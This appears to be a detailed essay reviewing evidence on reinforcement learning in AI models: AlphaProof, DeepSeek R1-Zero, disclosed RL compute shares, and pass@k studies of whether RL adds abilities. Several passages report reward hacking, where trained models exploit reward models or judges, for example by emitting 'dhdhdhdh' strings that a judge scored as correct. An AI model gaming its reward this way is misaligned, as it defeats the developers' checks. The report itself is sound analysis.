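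A copy of AlphaProof then trains on these variants and the original problem in the same RL loop, which updates its parameters. DeepMind calls this test-time RL. Hubert and colleagues report that AlphaProof solved 33.2% of 258 past IMO problems, excluding geometry, with two TPU-minutes per problem and 43.7% with twelve TPU-hours. Test-time RL raised this to 53.9% with 50 TPU-days per problem and 58.3% with 500. It helped far more in algebra and number theory, where the final rates were above 70%, than in combinatorics, where the final rate was only 20.3%.

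This is closer to the essay's idea of an agent that keeps learning than anything an ordinary chat model does. But the stream of experience lasts only for one set of problems, and training for the next set starts again from the general version of AlphaProof.

### The 2024 Olympiad

DeepMind stopped the main training and fixed all settings before the organisers released the July 2024 IMO problems. Experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. One combinatorics problem was so awkward that they hadn't finished translating it by the end of the first day. In a side experiment, DeepMind's automatic translator correctly formalised three problems, the same three that AlphaProof solved. So human translation was part of the official result, but probably wasn't essential to it.

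Some problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, for example "find all functions such that…". For these, Gemini 1.5 Pro generated 500 candidate answers, and AlphaProof tried to disprove each in a ten-minute search. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to the first problem and 98% of those to the second, but only 7% of those to the sixth. It then looked for full proofs of the remaining answers.

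AlphaProof solved both algebra problems and the number theory problem, including problem six, which only five human contestants solved. Each proof took two to three days of test-time RL, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours for all six problems. A separate DeepMind system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved either of the two combinatorics problems. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers judged AlphaProof's proofs by the official rules and gave them full marks.

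The total was 28 points out of 42, one short of gold. Silver and Sutton call AlphaProof the first program to win a medal at the IMO, but AlphaProof earned 21 of those points, which would have been a bronze, since silver began at 22 that year. The two systems together earned the silver that DeepMind announced, with help from Gemini and the translators.

### Is AlphaProof a language model?

The network is built much like a language model. It has the same general design, a transformer, and DeepMind pretrained it to predict text. It writes its tactics as text too.

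But the essay's claim was about "the large language models that epitomise human-centric AI", and AlphaProof isn't one of them. Its network reads Lean states and replies with Lean tactics, so it cannot discuss a proof with a user or answer a question about history. Much of its strength comes from a search program, which language models don't normally have. Only Gemini, the system's translator, is clearly a large language model. It did not learn from AlphaProof's proofs in the main loop, although DeepMind did use AlphaProof to check some translations before training Gemini on them.

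AlphaProof therefore shows that experience can improve a network pretrained on human text, which supports the view that the shift has begun. It doesn't show that a general language model had started to improve this way, and the essay relies on DeepSeek-R1 for that claim.

### R1-Zero and what it learned from

DeepSeek trained two models, and the sentence that Silver and Sutton quote is about R1-Zero, the one with less human help. DeepSeek trained it by applying RL directly to a base model, without first showing it worked examples (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). DeepSeek-R1, the model meant for users, also went through imitation and preference training.

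The base model had 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek used a short prompt to instruct it to reason first and then give an answer, each between its own markers. The training used GRPO with 16 attempts per question and gave equal weight to a correct result, which a program checked, and the requested format. DeepSeek avoided trained reward models here because it had found that, in long training runs, the model being trained learns to exploit their mistakes.

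After 10,400 updates and about 5.3 million attempts, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. The score was 86.7% when it answered each question several times and only the most common answer counted.

The improvement looks larger when measured from 15.6% than it would against a more conventional training recipe. DeepSeek-V3, the same base model after the company's usual imitation and RL, scored 39.2%. R1-Zero is still almost 39 points better, and the difference is about as large on a Chinese competition, CNMO 2024, where V3 scored 43.2% and R1-Zero 88.1%. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because V3 was trained to be a general assistant and Guo and colleagues did not match the computation used to train the two models. Even so, ordinary post-training seems unlikely to have closed such a gap.

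R1-Zero also learned to write much longer solutions, in which it checked its work and tried other approaches. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. Guo and colleagues did not reward this behaviour directly, and they attribute the growing length to the model alone. That gives the model slightly too much credit. It found the behaviour useful by trial and error, but the team also allowed it to write more. The word "wait" became common after about 8,000 updates, and at 8,200 the team doubled the maximum length of an attempt, after which both length and accuracy jumped.

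People supplied most of the questions and everything needed to mark the answers. The dataset includes 26,000 mathematics problems from exams and competitions, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems, some of which a program generated. (These add up to 80,000, but DeepSeek says it went through the data 1.6 times, which implies about 208,000 questions. The paper doesn't explain the difference.) R1-Zero did without worked solutions, which is a narrower achievement than doing without human data.

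R1-Zero's experience was also more limited than AlphaProof's. It wrote one continuous text and got a score at the end, with no tools and no way to see the effect of one step before taking the next. For mathematics problems, the score depended only on whether its answer matched one that people already knew. The programming problems, where the reward depended on running the code, are better evidence of learning from consequences. R1-Zero improved on V3 in programming too, with a rating of 1444 against 1134 on problems from the competition site Codeforces.

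### What DeepSeek put back

R1-Zero was a poor product because its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and it was weak at tasks such as writing. To make R1, DeepSeek returned to the base model and first trained it on a few thousand worked examples. R1-Zero had produced the solutions, and people and another model had rewritten them in a more natural style. After a stage of RL on reasoning, the team trained the base model again on about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 were correct solutions from the RL stage, and the other 200,000 covered tasks such as writing and translation. The last stage was RL with both checkable rewards and preferences.

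| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after first examples | After RL on reasoning | After 800,000 examples | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (%) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| Codeforces rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| Following instructions, IF-Eval (%) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| Open-ended requests, AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

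The additional stages did almost nothing to improve performance in competition mathematics. R1 scored two points above R1-Zero on the AIME and nine points below it on CNMO. But the additional stages greatly improved how well the model followed instructions and answered ordinary requests. Which kind of training mattered more therefore depends on the task, and people using R1 in early 2025 benefited from both.

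The third column shows a result that makes imitation and experience harder to separate. After learning to imitate a few thousand examples, the base model scored 59.0% on the AIME, compared with 15.6% for R1-Zero at the start of its training. But R1-Zero had discovered the solutions in those examples through RL, so the knowledge in them came partly from experience. The preferences were not straightforwardly human either, since DeepSeek-V3 judged the 66,000 pairs of answers that trained the reward model for helpfulness. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 updates because longer training with them led to reward hacking.

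### What the base model had already read

The strongest doubt about R1-Zero is that its base model may already have been trained on many solutions written by other AI models, in which case RL might have needed only to make it use what it had copied. Guo and colleagues say that they trained the base model on web pages and electronic books and did not deliberately add synthetic data. But they acknowledge that some pages contained a significant number of answers from OpenAI's models, from which the base model may have learned indirectly. They add that the training data included a lot of mathematics and code, and that this exposure to reasoning allowed the base model to produce plausible solutions for RL to select from.

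This can explain only so much, because the base model's knowledge ended in July 2024 and OpenAI didn't release o1, its first model trained for long reasoning, until that September. The AI-written answers in the data must have come mainly from older models, which didn't usually write thousands of words of self-correction. The base model could still have learned from those answers to set out solutions step by step, and from human forum posts to write "wait" before correcting a mistake.

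The AIME problems may also have leaked into the training data, as the competition took place early in 2024. DeepSeek removed texts that shared a run of ten words or symbols with a test question or solution, about six million texts in mathematics alone, but it concedes that this misses paraphrases. CNMO 2024 took place after the cutoff, so R1-Zero's 88.1% there is much better evidence against memorised answers than its AIME score. The model could still have used methods it learned from its training data, and other experiments are needed to show whether RL in general does more than bring out abilities the base model already has.

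R1-Zero nevertheless supports the "begun" reading. A general language model improved greatly by learning from its own attempts, and its advantage over the conventional version of the same model is too large to dismiss. R1-Zero offers much less support for the idea that experience was taking over from human data, since RL started from a model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. DeepSeek similarly concludes that the pretrained model already had substantial potential, and that good questions, a reliable checker and enough computation unlocked it.

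### Had AlphaProof eclipsed the human-centred systems?

Silver and Sutton wrote in April 2025 that AlphaProof had eclipsed "human-centric approaches" at the IMO, a fair claim at the time. Hubert and colleagues likewise write that the competition had "so far remained out of reach" for language models, citing studies in which the models were poor at writing complete proofs.

That sentence was already out of date when *Nature* published it in November. In July 2025, an advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems at that year's IMO, scoring 35 points, enough for a gold medal. People sometimes credit the gold to AlphaProof, as the title of the blog post *AlphaProof at the IMO* does, but the post attributes it to Gemini. Gemini and the OpenAI model both read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within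 the time allowed to contestants. They did not need Lean, expert translators or a separate program for geometry.

The problems differed between the two years, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the natural-language systems clearly did better in less time. If those systems count as human-centred, the essay's example was no longer convincing within three months.

It isn't obvious that they count. Google said it had trained its model with new RL techniques on problem-solving and theorem-proving data, and had given it a collection of good solutions and some general advice about IMO problems. OpenAI credited general-purpose RL and more computation while the model was working. Neither company said in its announcement how much training data came from people and how much from the model, or how the proofs were judged during training. The method of judging matters because a program can compare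 a final number with the right answer, but it can't certify a proof in ordinary prose as Lean's kernel can certify a formal one. If people, or a model trained on their judgements, marked the proofs, the reward was closer to the human data that Silver and Sutton want to leave behind.

The 2025 results thus weaken the argument that AlphaProof won because it interacted with a formal system, but they make the broader claim about language models more credible, because general models had overtaken AlphaProof, apparently with the help of RL. It is unclear from the companies' accounts how much RL contributed compared with better pretraining and human solutions.

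## How much of the training computation goes to reinforcement learning?

Silver and Sutton sketched their graph without measurements, but a few developers have since disclosed how much computation they used for RL, or at least for post-training as a whole. Based on these figures, RL appears to have grown from a minor final step into one of the main uses of computation in building some models. Critics doubt that models learn much from RL relative to the computation it uses.

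Developers measure computation in arithmetic operations or in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of a GPU, the kind of chip used to train most models.

### The disclosed figures

DeepSeek has published the most detail. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.788 million GPU-hours for the full training of DeepSeek-V3. Post-training, which included imitation and RL, took 5,000 of them, or about 0.2%. DeepSeek then used 100,000 GPU-hours for the RL that turned the same base model into R1-Zero. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts this at 3.75% of the pretraining computation. So even for the language model that Silver and Sutton cited as a sign of the new era, more than 96% of the training time went to text.

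For *DeepSeek-V3.2*, released in December 2025, DeepSeek raised its computing budget for post-training to more than 10% of that for pretraining. If pretraining took about as many GPU-hours as it had for DeepSeek-V3, post-training took at least 266,000, more than fifty times the 5,000 of a year earlier. DeepSeek argued that open models were worse at hard tasks because their developers had used too little computation for post-training.

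xAI had already claimed a much larger share in July 2025. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes RL "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, using more than ten times as much computation as before. The announcement gives no absolute figures. Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, reproduces a chart from the launch video which suggests that RL had caught up with pretraining.

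Other statements from the launch are harder to reconcile. According to R&D World, Elon Musk said that training had grown tenfold from Grok 3 to Grok 4, but Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that the tenfold growth was in RL. If both models had the same pretraining, and RL grew tenfold to match it, total computation less than doubled, from 1.1 to 2 times the pretraining amount. Jimmy Ba, a co-founder of xAI, also claimed that Grok 4 used ten times as much RL computation as any rival model, although rivals had not published their figures. Outsiders had little to check these claims against, since xAI had not described how it built the model when *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* was published.

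The highest figures come from Cursor. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) states that Cursor increased RL twentyfold on the same pretrained model and that post-training used more computation than pretraining the base model. Three months later, Cursor released Composer 2.5, built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *Introducing Composer 2.5* states that 85% of the model's computation went into "additional training and RL". This includes further pretraining, so 85% is an upper limit for RL.

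Some of these figures are shares of the total training computation, and others are relative to pretraining. The table converts them all to amounts relative to pretraining. The Composer 2.5 figure is based on the assumption that the remaining 15% went to training the Kimi base.

| Model | Released | Later training, relative to pretraining | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 0.2% | All post-training, in GPU-hours |
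| R1-Zero | January 2025 | 3.75% | RL only, in GPU-hours |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About 100% | RL only; unit not given |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Over 10% | All post-training, by cost |
| Composer 1.5 | February 2026 | Over 100% | All post-training; unit not given |
| Composer 2.5 | May 2026 | About 570% | Further pretraining and RL; unit not given |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are missing because they appear to have disclosed no such figure for any model. OpenAI came closest with graphs of o1's test scores against the computation spent on RL. Ord points out that the original version had no numbers on the computation axis and another version had only relative ones. Khatri and colleagues cite OpenAI for a more than tenfold increase in RL computation from o1 to o3, but the amount for o1 is unknown, so o3's amount can't be calculated from this. Ord guessed in November 2025 that RL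 still used slightly less computation than pretraining at all three companies, though the gap was probably small.

The evidence for a shift in computation comes from one large American laboratory that published few details, one Chinese developer that published many, and a company that specialises in coding. It shows that RL can be a major part of training a competitive model, but not that this is typical of the most capable models.

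### Twentyfold growth from a small start

Cursor's two statements about Composer 1.5 also allow a rough estimate for its predecessor, Composer 1. If RL made up all of Composer 1.5's post-training and used exactly as much computation as pretraining, then Composer 1, with a twentieth of the RL, used 5% as much computation for RL as for pretraining. The true figure could be higher, because Cursor says Composer 1.5's post-training used more computation than pretraining, or lower, because post-training may have included more than RL.

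RL could also grow so quickly because it started small. If pretraining counts as 1 unit of computation, increasing RL twentyfold, from 0.05 units to 1, less than doubled the total, from 1.05 units to 2. Another twentyfold increase would raise the total to 21 units, adding more than nine times as much computation as all the training before it.

Comparing Composer 2 with Composer 2.5 is a better test of what the extra training achieved. Both started from the same version of Kimi K2.5, so Moonshot's pretraining cannot explain the difference between them. Cursor reports that the score rose from 61.7% to 69.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, and from 52.2% to 63.2% on the harder tasks of Cursor's own benchmark. Cursor's own further pretraining might explain some of the improvement, but the company doesn't report separate results for that stage. The comparison is therefore good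 evidence that later training can account for all of the improvement from one model to the next, but weaker evidence that the improvement came from learning from experience.

### Why the shares are hard to compare

The amount of arithmetic done in a GPU-hour depends on the task. When a model learns from a finished text, the GPU can process all the tokens at once. But the model has to generate an attempt one token at a time, and the GPU spends much of that time fetching parameters from memory. By a common rule of thumb, learning from a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating it, yet generation often takes longer.

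Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that chips run at 15–35% of their maximum speed in pretraining but only 5–20% in RL. At the midpoints of these ranges, chips do half as much arithmetic in an hour of RL as in an hour of pretraining, so R1-Zero's 3.75% of the time amounts to a little under 2% of the arithmetic. At the extremes, the share could be anywhere from 0.5% to 5%.

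Idle chips make the comparison even less reliable. Khatri and colleagues used some of their GPUs to generate attempts and the rest to train on them. When each group kept working instead of waiting for the other to finish a whole batch, training reached about the same final performance sooner. A team with poor scheduling could therefore report a larger RL budget for the same amount of learning.

Some of the RL that benefits a model may be counted in another model's compute total. DeepSeek taught DeepSeek-V3 to reason partly by training it to imitate models of the R1 series, and the 5,000 hours presumably don't include the RL used to train those models. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the company trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and programming with large amounts of RL, then used their outputs as training data for the final model. It's not clear whether the 10% includes the specialists'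 training. The final stage also mixed checkable tasks with human preferences, so even an exact figure for RL would overstate the share of computation spent on learning from experience.

Pretraining computation is no easier to count. Cursor built on Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot had already pretrained, so all of Cursor's own computation went into later training. If SemiAnalysis is right that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o, one could divide GPT-4o's pretraining computation among those models or count all of it for each one. Counting less pretraining makes the same amount of RL a larger percentage of the total.

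The figures in the table also leave out experiments. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research spending as they prepared to go public, and Epoch AI found that final training runs accounted for only a minority of the computation. The table covers particular models, and reinforcement learning's share of a company's total research computation may be quite different.

### At most one bit per attempt

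Even an exact measure of RL's share would leave open how much a model learns from it. Information theory sets an upper limit. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a model passes a task with probability *p*, finding out whether it passed gives on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit when the chance of success is 50%, 0.47 when it is 10% or 90%, and only 0.08 when it is 1%. The length of the attempt doesn't appear in the formula. An agent may write a million tokens over several hours, and a pass-or-fail reward will still supply at most one bit.

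Next-token prediction shows the model the correct token, not just whether its guess was wrong. If the model gave that token probability *p*, the token supplies −log₂ *p* bits of information, which is 1 bit for a probability of 50% and 6.6 bits for 1%. In Patel's example, an untrained model completing "The sky is" gives "blue" a probability of 0.001%, so the correct word supplies 16.6 bits. With trial and error, the model might guess "halcyon", which would reveal only that this word was wrong and leave nearly all of its vocabulary to try. Each guess would supply about 0.0002 bits on average.

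Ord makes a similar comparison for whole training runs in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Because text is fairly predictable, Ord estimates that a token supplies only about 3 bits for most of pretraining. A reasoning model often writes more than 10,000 tokens before it receives a reward, which comes to less than 0.0001 bits per token. Ord considers a million tokens a reasonable guess for the longest tasks that models can sometimes complete. At that length, RL would provide about a millionth as much information per unit of computation as pretraining.

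The published figures for R1-Zero give a similar result. Its 5.3 million attempts supplied at most 5.3 million bits (about 660 kilobytes) of information about whether its answers were right. At 3 bits per token, the 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining supplied about 5.5 terabytes. Per GPU-hour, RL supplied at most 53 bits and pretraining about 17 million.

Yet R1-Zero's AIME score rose by more than 60 points with those 660 kilobytes, so the number of bits is a poor guide to how much a model improves on a particular test.

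Part of the explanation is that some bits are more useful for training than others. Patel gives the example of a sentence beginning "Bob's favorite color is", where the next word carries information but a model can't learn anything general from it. Ord likewise concedes that the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is of little use, whereas the result of a task is nearly always relevant to that task. Patel adds that a text may explain how to do something but leave out how the writer noticed and corrected mistakes. A model that tries the task itself can find out which corrections work for it.

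Ord also acknowledges that his figures are upper limits. A model may not absorb all the information in a text, and a reward for partial success could carry more than one bit, though he doubts that it would add more than a few useful bits. He argues that the limits matter in practice because RL is narrower than pretraining. Earlier models surprised their developers with unplanned abilities because pretraining covers subjects as different as fashion advice and the politics of the Ming dynasty. RL trains models deeply in the subjects that developers choose, so Ord expects fewer such surprises as RL grows.

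If Ord is right, experience could become the main source of improvement in mathematics and programming while contributing little elsewhere. That shift would be narrower than the one Silver and Sutton predicted, and measuring RL's share of training computation would not detect the difference. But Ord offers this as a hypothesis, and his supporting examples are older programs that played Atari and board games. Those programs had no pretraining on text, so they may be a poor guide to how widely a language model can apply what it learns through RL.

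The one-bit limit also applies only to the reward, not to experience in general. A coding agent reads files, error messages and test results throughout an attempt, and these contain far more than one bit. The usual RL update makes little use of them because it only changes the probability of the agent's own tokens. An agent that also learned to predict what its tools would return, as Silver and Sutton's world model would, could learn from every step. Patel makes a related point about entrepreneurs, who learn much more from running a company for years than whether it succeeded.

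### Which step deserved the credit?

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, objects more to the way training spreads a reward over an attempt than to how little information the reward contains. In October 2025, he told Patel that RL amounts to "sucking supervision through a straw". A model may try a problem a hundred times and get the right answer three times. Training then makes every token in those three attempts more probable, including the wrong turns the model took before it found the solution. A person would review the work and decide which parts had gone well.

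GRPO's comparison of attempts removes some of this noise, since wrong turns that are equally common among successes and failures roughly cancel. But the model has to generate many attempts, so Karpathy's objection is largely about how much computation RL takes. In the same conversation, he said that imitation was much worse, and that RL lets a model discover solutions a person might never think of.

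Karpathy explained why it is difficult to apply the obvious remedy, which is to reward each step instead of only the final result. A simple program can check a final answer against the right one, but it can't tell how promising half a solution is. If a language model judges the steps, training will sooner or later produce text that the judge wrongly scores highly. In one case he described, the scores suddenly became perfect because the solutions started sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", which the judge rated as certainly correct. Developers can train the judge to reject that string, but the new judge will have other weaknesses. Karpathy thought that such rewards might work for ten or twenty training steps, but not for a hundred or a thousand.

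Cursor trained Composer 2.5 with a method that gives feedback on a single step without asking a judge for a score, according to its May 2026 research post. For example, an agent might make hundreds of tool calls, one of which names a tool that doesn't exist. The agent gets an error message, carries on and completes the task, so the mistake hardly affects its final reward. Cursor goes back to that point in the attempt and inserts a hint, such as a list of the available tools. The hint makes the model less likely to call the wrong tool and more likely to call a valid one. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards those with it, for that message only. Cursor still uses the ordinary reward for the whole attempt as well.

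This method resolves much of Karpathy's objection, but only for mistakes that someone or something can locate and describe. The model receives target probabilities for many tokens instead of a share of a single reward, and the correction applies only to the faulty part of the attempt. Cursor doesn't report how much the method improved Composer 2.5.

Training with hints is also less purely learning from experience. The error message is a consequence of the agent's action, but the hint describes what the agent should have done. Cursor also used hints to change the model's coding style and how it communicates, and there the feedback is closer to a person's preference than to a grounded reward.

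### Ten thousand times the training

Ord's other argument is about how quickly performance improves as RL grows. Ord starts from two graphs that OpenAI published with o1, each showing the model's score on the AIME as computation increases a hundredfold. When the additional computation goes to RL, the score rises from about 33% to 66%. When it goes to inference, letting the finished model think for longer, the score rises from about 20% to 80%.

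Each tenfold increase in inference adds about 30 percentage points, and each tenfold increase in RL adds about half as many. Raising the score from 20% to 80% therefore takes 100 times as much inference or 10,000 times as much RL. Ord found the same rate in a later OpenAI graph, where the score rose from about 26% to 88% as RL grew 10,000-fold from early o1 to o3. He also noticed that o3 matched o1 with about a third of the tokens, as one would expect if ten times the RL had the same effect as three times the inference.

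Early increases in RL added little to total training computation. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase in RL, from 1% to 10% of pretraining computation, raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times that of pretraining. Once RL uses as much computation as pretraining, as xAI claimed for Grok 4, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and each one after that by nearly ten. Ord estimated in November 2025 that RL computation had grown about a millionfold while at most doubling the total. He expected one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before further RL growth required large increases in total computation.

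Ord then compared RL with pretraining, which grew about a hundredfold with each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4. Earlier studies suggest that a hundredfold increase in pretraining improves performance about as much as a 1,000-fold increase in inference. By Ord's exchange rate between inference and RL, the same improvement would take a million times as much RL. Starting from Grok 4, that would mean replacing each of xAI's 200,000 GPUs with five data centres the size of the whole cluster. Ord calls this an educated guess, and it combines several rough estimates, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor for such an increase to be affordable.

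Ord thinks the poor returns fit his calculation of bits, but the connection is weaker than it seems. If RL supplied 10,000 times less information throughout training, every gain would take 10,000 times as much computation, but each further tenfold increase in computation would still bring the same improvement. Returns would diminish faster than in pretraining only if RL became less informative as training went on. This may happen when attempts get longer, as R1-Zero's did, but it would explain at most part of the effect. Evidence against one of Ord's arguments therefore isn't necessarily evidence against the other.

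Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that many of the gains from RL depend on longer reasoning, but disputes how much follows from the OpenAI graphs. It points out that Ord read the slopes from a few data points, and that OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was still a small part of the cost. Better algorithms and more varied tasks have probably improved the returns since then. Ord's exchange rate also can't hold for every task, because RL lets models do some tasks that they couldn't do before with any amount of inference.

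Epoch AI also argues that the cost of long reasoning falls quickly. To reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. Even with GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost fell by about two thirds in eight months. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that costs generally fall by a factor of five to ten per year, but warns that smaller models trained to imitate larger ones may do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use.

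This is a good reply to worries about what users will pay, but a weaker one to Ord's claim about training, because cheaper access to an existing level of ability doesn't show that more RL will produce the next one. That depends on how steeply scores rise with RL computation, and Epoch AI's case that the slope can improve rests mainly on the study by Khatri and colleagues. In one of the study's comparisons, the score rose more than twice as steeply with the team's own recipe as with GRPO. If OpenAI had achieved a similar improvement on the AIME, a tenfold increase in RL computation would have raised the score about as much as a tenfold increase in inference computation, and the figure of 10,000 would shrink to about 100. But the study's experiments used far less computation than o1 and o3, as Epoch AI acknowledges.

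### Where the returns level off

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on finding out how RL improves with computation. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems, with 16 attempts at each problem in a batch. They kept 1,000 problems aside and measured how often the model solved them as training went on. The results fit an S-shaped curve:

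R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the initial success rate, C is the computation spent on RL, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 30%, has a ceiling of 61%, and has B equal to 2. It reaches 45.5% at C_mid, 54.8% with twice as much computation, 59.2% with four times as much, and 60.7% with ten times as much, so going from four to ten times C_mid adds only 1.5 points.

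Developers can use the curve to predict the outcome of a long run from its early results. For their largest experiment, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000, and the measured results followed it closely. Such forecasts had long been possible for pretraining but not for RL. They reduce the risk of an expensive run, which may encourage developers to spend more on RL whatever Ord's exchange rate turns out to be.

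Given this curve, Ord's straight lines seem to describe only the middle of a longer trend, as he suspected. RL can do much better than his rule suggests in the steep part of the curve and much worse near the ceiling. Short experiments can therefore mislead in either direction. Khatri and colleagues found, for example, that small batches of problems looked better early in training but led to a lower ceiling than large ones.

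Some changes raised the ceiling itself. In one early version of the recipe, the programs that generated attempts and those that trained on them calculated slightly different probabilities. More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer reduced this mismatch and raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Allowing longer attempts also raised it, though the model learned more slowly at first. A larger base model raised it too. A version of Meta's Llama 4 outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL computation.

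That last result makes it hard to divide the credit between pretraining and RL. A developer with a stronger base model gets more out of the same RL, so a growing share of computation for RL doesn't imply that pretraining matters less. This benefit may be one reason Cursor, which gained so much from later training, is now working with xAI's successor, SpaceXAI, to train a much larger model from scratch. Cursor plans to use ten times as much total computation for it.

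The ceilings apply to a model that practises on a fixed set of problems until little is left to learn from it, not to learning from experience in general. Khatri and colleagues fitted each curve for one model that went through one set of problems repeatedly, and they permanently dropped any problem the model already solved at least 90% of the time. They tested programming only briefly and left agents that use tools to later work. Silver and Sutton's prediction depends on agents that keep meeting harder tasks, and no comparable curve exists for such agents.

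## Does reinforcement learning add abilities or bring out those learned from text?

RL may have improved R1-Zero by teaching it to solve problems that were beyond the base model, or by making it reliable at problems the base model could already solve occasionally, which researchers call elicitation. Either way, some of the improvement comes from experience, which is enough for the "begun" reading. But if RL mostly elicits what models learned from text, human data remains the main source of their abilities, and the "dominant" reading looks much weaker.

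### Counting a success in any of k attempts

Testing a model once per problem can't distinguish these explanations, because a model that fails once might succeed on the next try. Researchers therefore let a model attempt each problem many times and measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 is a better guide to which problems a model can solve at all.

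Making exactly k attempts gives a noisy estimate. Researchers usually make a larger number of attempts, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k wrong attempts. The fraction is therefore the chance that k randomly chosen attempts are all wrong. With eight attempts, two of them correct, there are 70 ways to choose four, and 15 of these contain only wrong attempts. Pass@4 is therefore 1 − 15/70, or about 79%.

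Suppose a test has 100 problems. A base model solves each of 80 problems in 5% of its attempts and never solves the other 20. After RL, the model solves each of 60 problems in 90% of its attempts and never solves the other 40.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | RL-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 54% |
| 10 | 32% | 60% |
| 28 | 61% | 60% |
| 256 | 80% | 60% |

The base model overtakes the RL-trained one at 28 attempts, so it can solve more problems when given enough attempts, and RL has made some problems harder for the model to solve. RL may still have added some abilities. The averages would be the same if the base model could never solve ten of the 60 problems that the RL-trained model solves, so one has to compare the lists of solved problems too.

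The crossing is also a poor guide to which model is more useful. On a problem the base model can solve, about 13 of its 256 answers would be right, and a user who couldn't check them wouldn't know which ones.

### Where base models overtook

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLVR and found such crossings in mathematics, programming and problems that include images. Most of the models were from Qwen2.5, an open family from the Chinese company Alibaba, and had 7 to 32 billion parameters. They also tested Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. For mathematics, the RL had started directly from the base model, mostly using GRPO on the GSM8K and MATH problems. Both versions of each model received the same instructions, without worked examples, and made up to 1,024 attempts at each problem on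 the hardest tests.

The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, one RL-trained model led its base model by nearly 30 points at first, but the base model overtook it with enough attempts.

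The lists of solved problems support the same conclusion. A base model with 7 billion parameters solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, and its RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RL-trained model solved 20, including only one that the starting model had not solved.

Yue and colleagues also measured the perplexity of the RL-trained model's solutions under the base model. Perplexity is higher when a model gives a text's tokens lower probabilities, and is 2 if it gives every token a probability of one half. The RL-trained model's solutions had perplexities as low as those of the base model's own more typical solutions. This suggests that RL picked out a way of reasoning that was already common in the base model, though the comparison covered only two problems.

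Another experiment followed a 7-billion-parameter model through GRPO training on 2,000 competition problems, with 821 similar problems held back for testing:

| Training steps | Practised problems, pass@1 | Practised problems, pass@256 | Held-back problems, pass@1 | Held-back problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
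| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the useful learning took place in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 hardly changed. After that, the model improved by 16 points on the problems it was trained on but only 3 on other problems, where its pass@256 fell by more than 4 points. With 128 problems per step, 450 steps amount to about 29 passes through the same 2,000 problems, so at least part of the narrowing may come from overtraining on a small set.

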